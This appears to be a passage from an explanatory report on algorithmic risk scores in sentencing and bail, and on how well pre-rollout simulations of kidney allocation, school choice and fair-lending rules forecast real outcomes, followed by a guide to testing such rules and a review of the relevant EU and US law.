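The scores explain only part of the increase. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The gap was still 12 to 13% when the researchers compared defendants before the same judge and adjusted for a second risk estimate that used race and more detailed records. Differences in predictable risk are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

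Virginia revised the score in 2013, dropping employment and marital status, two of the four main sources of the racial difference. According to the draft, the revision did not detectably change reoffending or racial gaps in sentencing.

Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* gives a more favourable account, describing Yi-Jen Ho's study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Ho found that the recommendation made low-risk people 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for theft. This is compatible with no change overall, because judges could have become harsher on everyone else. Ho also found that judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants.

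Among people recommended for an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of those who received one reoffended, compared with 26% of those whom judges locked up anyway. According to the press release, this means that following the score reduces reoffending. But judges may have locked up people who looked more dangerous for reasons the score didn't account for, so the comparison can't show that the alternative punishment caused the difference.

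### Racial gaps in Kentucky's bail decisions

Kentucky advised judges to set no money bail for the 90% of defendants with low or moderate risk, a more lenient recommendation than Virginia's. Albright compared how often these defendants avoided money bail before and after June 2011. The control group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The estimates come from about 142,000 cases, 84% with white defendants.

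Albright estimates that the recommendation made white defendants 17.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, but Black defendants only 9.4 points more likely. Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received similar treatment before the law, but afterwards white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

If the recommendation alone had decided every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. In practice, discretion widened the gap to 9.3 points across all risk levels.

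Most of this came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial gap in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Suppose two judges each set no money bail for 30% of defendants. One sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants and raises the rate to 50%. The other sees 500 of each and raises it to 35%. Each judge treats Black and white defendants the same, but overall about 45% of white defendants and 38% of Black defendants now avoid money bail.

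Kentucky's judges followed this pattern. With each additional 10 points in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for whether a county is rural, so some other difference between urban and rural courts could be responsible.

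### The case for following scores more closely

Stevenson and Doleac think that estimates of large safety gains from risk scores exaggerate judges' mistakes. Some researchers expect such gains because people are poor at predicting crime, and one simulation of bail decisions suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. But a judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison may have assessed the risk correctly and decided that prison would still be wrong. Judges may therefore have good reason to depart from a recommendation, even though Kentucky's results might suggest that they should follow it.

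This objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail. A sentence is supposed to reflect how much punishment a person deserves, whereas bail is meant to ensure that a defendant returns to court and does not endanger anyone before then. Reluctance to blame the young is therefore a weaker reason to depart from a bail score, though Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be unwilling to jail teenagers in either setting.

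Discretion can also correct errors, since a judge may know something the form leaves out, as hotline staff in Allegheny County sometimes did. In Virginia, however, the draft found no sign that judges were correcting the score's predictions, because their departures were unrelated to the researchers' separate estimate of each defendant's risk. Judges departed more often for defendants who were young, female or unemployed, so they seem more likely to have been showing mercy than predicting risk more accurately.

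If a state agrees with its judges that young people deserve leniency, it could write that leniency into the rule. It could remove age from the score, which would make the predictions less accurate, or keep age and set a more generous threshold for people under 23. Judges would then have less reason to depart from the recommendation, and the state could ask them to justify any remaining departures. This would preserve leniency for the young while leaving less room for unequal treatment by race.

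The effect of closer adherence also depends on what judges would otherwise do. The Virginia simulations show a much clearer effect on age gaps than on racial gaps because judges were already harsh on Black defendants but lenient toward young ones. The Equal Justice Initiative, an advocacy group, reports that full compliance would have increased both gaps, but only the increase in the age gap appears in all four simulations in the appendix. Recommendations can also make decisions harsher. McKay notes that new recommendations increased immigration detention.

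Judges may also ignore a score for practical reasons. Some in Virginia said they had no training in using it or no local programme to send people to. In a survey there, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* finds that judges vary widely in how far they follow bail scores, and says that adopting the scores has done little to reduce money bail or detention because judges so often ignore them.

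### Virginia's score in 2025

Virginia still uses risk scores at sentencing, now with one version for drug offences and another for theft and fraud. In the 2025 fiscal year, courts sent the commission 4,225 completed assessments, of which 49% recommended an alternative punishment. Judges imposed an alternative in 49.3% of those cases, compared with 44% in the score's early years, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of an alternative.

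About 24% of everyone assessed therefore received a recommended alternative, close to the legislature's original target of 25%. But a third of these alternatives included a jail term of less than a year in place of prison. Before the score existed, about a fifth of eligible defendants already avoided both jail and prison, so nearly reaching the target doesn't show that the score kept more people out of either.

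## What simulation can and cannot show before rollout

Agencies can simulate a new rule before they adopt it. When researchers later checked such forecasts, they often found them right about which groups would gain but wrong about how much. A computer can apply a rule exactly, so the errors came mainly from old data, poor guesses about who would enter the system, and changes in people's behaviour. Simulation is therefore more useful for rejecting bad options and deciding what to monitor than for predicting exact numbers, and agencies still need to test the rule live.

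### Four kinds of simulation

| Kind | What goes in | What the analyst changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification | Records of real people | The formula or threshold | Who is in the records and how everyone behaves |
| Queue replay | A waiting list, new arrivals and a rule for accepting offers | The order of the queue | The supply, and usually how people respond to offers |
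| System dynamics | Totals, the flows between them and feedback loops | A flow or the strength of a link | The equations that connect the totals |
| Agent-based model | Simulated individuals with rules of behaviour | The policy they face | The rules by which they respond |

*Reclassification* applies a new formula to old records, as in the lung function, tax audit and sentencing simulations. Because it simulates only the decision, it can show how many people would cross a threshold but not how many would then appeal, stop applying or commit a crime.

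In a *queue replay*, simulated patients join a list and organs arrive over time, and the program offers each organ in the order set by the new rule. This shows how giving one patient priority affects everyone further down the list, which reclassification would miss. The forecast for the 250-mile kidney circles was a queue replay.

*System dynamics* tracks totals instead of individuals. It can include *feedback loops*, in which a change eventually acts on its own cause. For example, a refused loan can leave a family with less in savings, which makes the next refusal more likely. Lam notes in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* that the causal graphs many fairness researchers use can't contain such loops.

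In an *agent-based model*, each simulated person follows rules of behaviour and reacts to the policy and to the others. The model can show how people might adapt, but the analyst has to supply the rules. The New York foster care simulation tracked individual children as well as totals, but nobody in it adapted to the algorithm.

### Forecasts for kidneys and lungs

The United States revised its kidney allocation rules in December 2014, based partly on a simulation that replayed the waiting list with 2010 data. In *Projection versus Reality* (2016), Gustafson, Israni and colleagues compared the simulation's forecast with results from the first nine months under the new rules. The figures below are probably percentage points in each group's share of transplants.

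| Increase in transplants | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 1% | Nearly 6% |
| Hispanic patients | 0.8% | Nearly 1.5% |
| Patients with antibodies against 99% of donors | 0.3% | 2% |
| Patients with antibodies against practically all donors | 2% | 9% |
| Patients with blood type B | 5% | 0.5% |
| Patients aged 18 to 34 | 5% | 4% |
| Kidneys shared with other areas | 2% | Nearly 10% |

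The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in every row, but five of the increases were about two to seven times as large as predicted. Some of the errors were connected. Patients with the most antibodies received far more transplants than expected, and because the rules required wide sharing for these patients, more kidneys travelled. An official who planned for a 2% increase in sharing would have been unprepared for the actual increase. Gustafson and colleagues, who work for the registry that runs the simulator, attribute the errors to the simulator's old data and its inability to predict which patients hospitals would add to the list and which organs they would accept.

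The network replaced service areas with 250-mile circles for lungs in November 2017, more than three years before it did so for kidneys. *Simulation vs. Reality* (Skeans, Pyke and colleagues, 2019) compared the forecast with results from the first eight months. The simulation predicted 140 transplants for every 100 years that patients spent waiting, but there were 202. It predicted 12.8 deaths over the same waiting time, but there were 19.2. The simulation was closer on the pattern across patients, since those with the most urgent scores had much higher transplant and death rates both in the simulation and in reality.

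The lung simulation used patients and donors from 2009 to 2011. Skeans and colleagues point out that the number of donors had since grown considerably and that the urgency score had changed. More donors could explain the extra transplants but not the extra deaths, so the patients on the list had probably changed too. This kind of error may not matter when an agency is choosing between two rules, because it could raise or lower the results for both by the same proportion. But the comparison covers only the new rule, so it can't show whether the simulation correctly predicted the difference the rule would make.

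A German model appears to fit much better. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* (Kakavand, Coemans and colleagues, 2026) simulated the years 2006 to 2017 and compared the results with the national transplant registry.

| | Simulation | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 19,517 | 19,517 |
| Patients on the list at the end | 11,828 | 11,722 |
| Patients removed because of death or poor health | 7,461 | 7,728 |
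| Median years from first dialysis to transplant | 6.95 | 5.81 |

The model matched the number of transplants perfectly because it was given the actual number of transplanted kidneys for each year, so the match isn't evidence of accuracy. The number of new patients and the removal rates also came from the registry used to check the model. The simulated waiting time, which depends more on how the model allocates kidneys, was more than a year too long. A harder test would be to build the model on data up to 2011 and forecast the following years.

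The researchers used the model to simulate Germany dropping a programme that gives kidneys from donors aged 65 and over mainly to recipients of that age who live nearby. The median wait fell from 7.9 to 7.2 years for adults under 65 but rose from 4.3 to 7.0 years for older patients. About 600 more people died or became too ill for a transplant while on the list. The share of recipients who would die or lose the new kidney within ten years fell from 48.1% to 46.4%. This was because fewer recipients died while their kidney was still working, as one would expect if younger people received more of the kidneys, but failures of the kidney itself became slightly more common.

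The model describes the trade-off usefully, but it includes only kidneys that reached a patient, so it can't show whether dropping the programme would cause more of the older kidneys to go unused. American experience suggests that this side effect is important.

### School choice in Boston

Boston provides an unusually strict test of forecasting because researchers published their forecasts in advance of a school-choice reform. Until 2013, the city had three zones, and families ranked the schools in their own zone and others close by. Officials wanted children to attend schools nearer home. For a typical applicant to the younger of two kindergarten grades, the plan they chose kept nine options, removed 16 and added three. Pathak and Shi (2014) set out to compare forecasting methods in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, and recorded their predictions before families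 submitted their choices.

One method was a statistical model that used earlier rankings to estimate how much families valued things like distance and test results. The other was a rule of thumb which assumed that families first choose a school that a sibling attends, then prefer schools in a better performance tier, and choose the closest within each tier. Both methods fed simulated rankings into the city's real assignment procedure to predict how far children would travel, how many would have no place, and what chance children in each neighbourhood had of getting into good schools.

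In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2018), Pathak and Shi report that the statistical model did better than the rule of thumb for the younger grade, but slightly worse on two of the three outcomes for the older grade. The main problem was predicting who would apply. More children than expected continued from the younger grade, fewer new families applied, and a separate office had changed the language test that determined who could enter programmes for English learners.

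When the researchers reran the forecasts with the real applicants, the statistical model beat the rule of thumb in both grades. Re-estimating it with choices made after the reform barely improved it, so families' preferences had stayed much the same. This is encouraging for simulation, but Boston was a favourable case because the reform mainly changed which schools were available, and families had nothing to gain under the city's procedure by misreporting their preferences. Hospitals that suddenly received many more kidney offers had more reason to change what they did.

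The errors could also have affected the city's decision. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans on the three outcomes in 14 neighbourhoods. The statistical model put two plans in the wrong order 16% of the time when it used the applicants they had predicted, and 5% of the time when it used the real applicants. The rule of thumb got nearly a third of the comparisons wrong, and guessing would get half wrong. The correct order is also an estimate, because Boston adopted only one of the plans.

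The researchers' forecast ranges were also too narrow. Before the reform, they tested the statistical model by forecasting a year in which the available schools did not change. Its 95% ranges should have contained about 95% of the results, but they contained only about 70%.

### Long-run effects of fairness rules

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues asked whether rules meant to protect a group could lower its credit scores. In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying a loan and loses 150 by defaulting. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The table shows the average result of a loan at different chances of repayment, with the bank's profit on a repaid loan set to 1.

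| Chance of repayment | Bank's profit | Change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +30 |
| 70% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 60% | −1.0 | −15 |

A bank that seeks only profit lends to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, but loans help borrowers on average down to about a 67% chance. A fairness rule that lowers the bank's cutoff to between those figures helps the additional borrowers on average, though lowering it well below 67% can hurt more people than it helps.

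Liu and colleagues applied this model to about 300,000 credit scores from 2003. Requiring the bank to lend to the same share of Black and white applicants lowered the Black group's average score. Requiring it to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group had about the same effect on scores as maximizing profit. When a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, it lent so cautiously that equal lending rates did not lower the Black group's average score. The same rule can therefore help or harm a group, depending on how cautious the bank already is.

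In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues extended the model to many rounds of lending. Their work shows that a bank can satisfy a fairness rule every year and still break it over the whole period, as Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym*. In an invented two-year example, the bank approves the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
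| Group A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 290 of 400 (72.5%) |
| Group B | 150 of 300 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |

Group B does worse overall because most of its applicants came in the year when the bank was strict.

In newer simulations, people can also stop applying. In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), applicants become less likely to apply as the lender refuses more people in their group. When the lender aimed to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates, 15 to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed for equal wealth instead, nearly everyone received a loan, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* also lets applicants opt out. It describes trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and keeping people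 in the system, which tests on fixed data would miss.

Palit and colleagues' results favour generous lending partly because their model assumes that a borrower who defaults ends up no poorer. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points, so lending to someone who is unlikely to repay can hurt them. According to Zhang and Hosoi, Williams and Kolter reversed another result by making small changes to how scores respond to loans in a similar model. In their version, unrestricted lending could increase inequality, while fairness rules sometimes removed it. Before using any of these results, a regulator would need evidence of how a default or a refusal actually affects a family.

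### When each part looks fair

A simulation can also reveal unfairness that an audit of a single tool would miss. *An Invitation to System-Wide Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz Cortés and Ghosh, 2020) describes an agent-based model of two neighbourhoods whose residents commit crimes at the same rate. Police arrest anyone they see committing a crime. A court then jails a random subset of those arrested, so its error rates are the same for both groups. The only bias is that more police start out in one neighbourhood, and they tend to return to places where they have already made arrests.

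Suppose police arrest 20 of every 100 residents in one neighbourhood and 5 of every 100 in another. In both, 60% of those arrested would not reoffend, and the court jails half of that group. An audit of the court would find no disparity. But people jailed who would not have reoffended make up 6% of all residents in the first neighbourhood (20% × 60% × 50%) and 1.5% in the second.

In the simulation, the gap in arrests between the two neighbourhoods grew the more closely police deployment followed past arrests. Starting with equal numbers of police in each did not reliably prevent the gap. In individual runs, one neighbourhood or the other often attracted much more policing by chance, but the average over many runs was close to equal, so reporting only the average would have hidden this.

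The model deliberately simplifies crime rates and police behaviour. It shows that a fair court can be part of an unfair system, but not how often this happens. The practical lesson for an agency is to count outcomes among everyone a system could affect, as well as among those who reach the stage where the agency uses the tool.

### The dispute over "Urban Dynamics"

People were arguing about how far to trust such models long before machine learning. In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated the growth and decline of a city. He tested four common remedies for poor city centres: providing jobs, training workers, giving the city federal money and building low-cost housing. In the simulation, their effects ranged from neutral to harmful. In a speech quoted by the blog Rebuilding Place in the Urban Space (2016), Forrester said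 that low-cost housing was the most damaging policy of all in the model.

The argument was that low-cost housing attracts people who need work and takes up land that businesses could have used. More people then compete for fewer jobs, and the city becomes poorer until it no longer attracts newcomers. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) extended this reasoning to government programmes in general.

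This chain of events is possible, but the simulation could not establish that it happened in real cities. Forrester relied heavily on his own judgment and that of people with experience of city government, and did not estimate the strength of each link from data. His simulated city also had a fixed area and no suburbs. People who left it disappeared from the results, so a policy that drove poor residents elsewhere could look like a success even if they were no better off.

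According to *A Systemic Shift*, an article on architectural history, Forrester nevertheless persuaded powerful officials, including some at the federal housing department, that his methods worked. But Alfeld, who had directed MIT's urban dynamics programmes in the early 1970s, acknowledged in *Urban dynamics*, 25 years after Forrester's book appeared, that planners had never made the model a central tool.

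In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee criticized the big urban simulations of the time in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models". Lee complained that they tried to explain too much at once, needed enormous amounts of data and were still too coarse to answer the questions officials had. They were also expensive, and so complicated that nobody could tell which assumption had produced a result. Lee recommended starting with a specific policy problem and building the simplest model that could help with it.

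Computing costs matter much less now. The German kidney model runs on a personal computer in under an hour, and its code is public. Lee's other objections still apply, because a faster computer does not supply missing data or show whether an assumption is true. Kakavand and colleagues likewise left out some rare types of transplant because added complexity can make results less reliable.

### Language models as simulated people

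Agent-based models need rules for how people behave, and some researchers now use language models instead of writing the rules by hand. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model predict each person's answers to survey questions. It matched their answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own two weeks later.

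Later evidence was less favourable. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their simulated "twins" in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than real people's. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Simulated tests of public programmes would therefore be least reliable for many of the people those programmes affect most.

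Newer models may be more accurate than the ones used in both studies. But answering a survey is different from deciding whether to appeal a benefit refusal or accept a kidney at three in the morning. Testing a language model on well-known reforms can also be misleading, because its training data may include the results. A fairer test would use a reform from after its training data ended, with the forecast recorded in advance, as in Boston. Until a model has passed such a test for the system in question, an agency could use it to suggest ways that people might respond, but should not rely on it to estimate how many will.

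### A test before rollout

An agency could apply these lessons in the following order.

1. **Name every goal and every group the rule could affect.** The list should include groups that are easy to overlook, such as parents in Amsterdam, as well as people who lose a place or a service when someone else gains one, and the staff who will have to do any extra work.

2. **Build the baseline.** The agency should simulate current practice with the same data and assumptions as the new rule. If it compares a simulated future with real past results, it can mistake the model's errors for effects of the rule.

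3. **Check the model on years it has not used.** A model built on data up to 2022 should be able to forecast 2023 and 2024, and should do better than simply repeating the 2022 figures. If the agency has changed its rules before, it should also check whether the model predicts the effect of that change. A model can forecast stable years well and still fail when the rule changes.

4. **Vary the doubtful assumptions.** These include who will apply, which caused most of the error in Boston. It helps to look for the point at which the conclusion changes. Suppose a new kidney rule would add 300 transplants a year if placement took no longer than before, and each extra hour would cost 100 transplants. The benefit disappears at three hours, so officials need to judge only whether a delay that long is plausible.

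5. **Let people respond.** The agency can run the model with staff following a score in a quarter, half or all of the cases where they would otherwise disagree, or with hospitals refusing 5 or 10% more offers. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for studying long-term fairness, describes its simulations as a type of "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on the model of the environment. The results are therefore a range of possibilities, not a single forecast.

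6. **Report the results as a trade-off frontier.** Suppose rule A misses 50 children in danger and leads to 900 needless investigations, B misses 60 and leads to 600, and C misses 70 and leads to 700. Officials can reject C because B is better on both counts. Choosing between A and B requires a judgment about how many needless investigations are acceptable to find ten more children. The report should also show whether B still beats C under the other assumptions.

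7. **Decide in advance which findings would stop the rollout.** For a kidney rule, these might be an increase of more than two percentage points in unused kidneys or a fall in transplants for any group. Officials should write the limits down before they see the results, when they have less reason to excuse a bad one. The same limits can apply to the pilot.

### Shadow runs, pilots and trials

Even a careful simulation can leave out the most important side effect, as the kidney forecast left out the time that refusals take. Live tests can catch some of these omissions, but each kind of live test has its own gaps.

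| Method | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Scores for current cases, with no effect on anyone | How staff and the public respond |
| Pilot | Real decisions and workloads | What would have happened without the change |
| Randomized trial | A fair comparison with current practice | Rare harms, slow effects and effects on the wider system |

In a *shadow run*, the model scores new cases while staff work as usual without seeing the results. This costs the agency little and can show whether the model flags far more people than expected, or whether the mix of applicants has changed since the model was tested. The agency still has to check a sample of cases to measure the model's mistakes.

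A *pilot* uses the rule on real cases. It needs a comparison group, which Amsterdam's pilot lacked, and enough cases. Amsterdam would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the rule wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women.

A *randomized trial* solves the comparison problem, but it can still be too small to give a precise answer. The Colorado trial of child protection scores, for example, was too small to estimate the effect on injuries precisely. Randomizing individuals also works badly when they compete for the same resource. If a trial gave half the patients on a kidney list priority under a new rule, they would receive kidneys that would otherwise have gone to the other half, and the rule would appear to increase transplants when it had only shifted them between groups. The network would have to randomize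 whole regions or introduce the rule in different places at different times.

Palit and colleagues argue that testing for long-term harm in live systems would mean using rules that researchers expect to fail, which is unethical and would conflict with fair-lending regulations. That is a good reason to simulate rules first and drop those that look harmful, but a weaker reason to avoid testing a rule that looks better than current practice, especially if the agency can end the trial early.

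### What the law requires

The most detailed duties are in the European Union's AI Act, which treats many systems for public benefits, policing and the courts as high-risk. Developers must test these systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and must examine the training data for possible bias. Before first using a system, a public body must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights. The assessment must cover whom the system is likely to affect, how staff will oversee it and what the body will do if something goes wrong. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

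The EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment before an organization uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Neither that law nor the EU's AI Act specifically requires a simulation of effects on the wider system. The AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a committee's points formula for allocating kidneys, although such a formula can have side effects as large as those of a machine learning model.

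The United States has no general law that requires public agencies to test algorithms before using them. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI and to test it before deployment in ways that reflect the results they expect in practice. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The instructions cover federal bodies such as the IRS, but not the state courts and county child protection agencies that use many of the scores described here.
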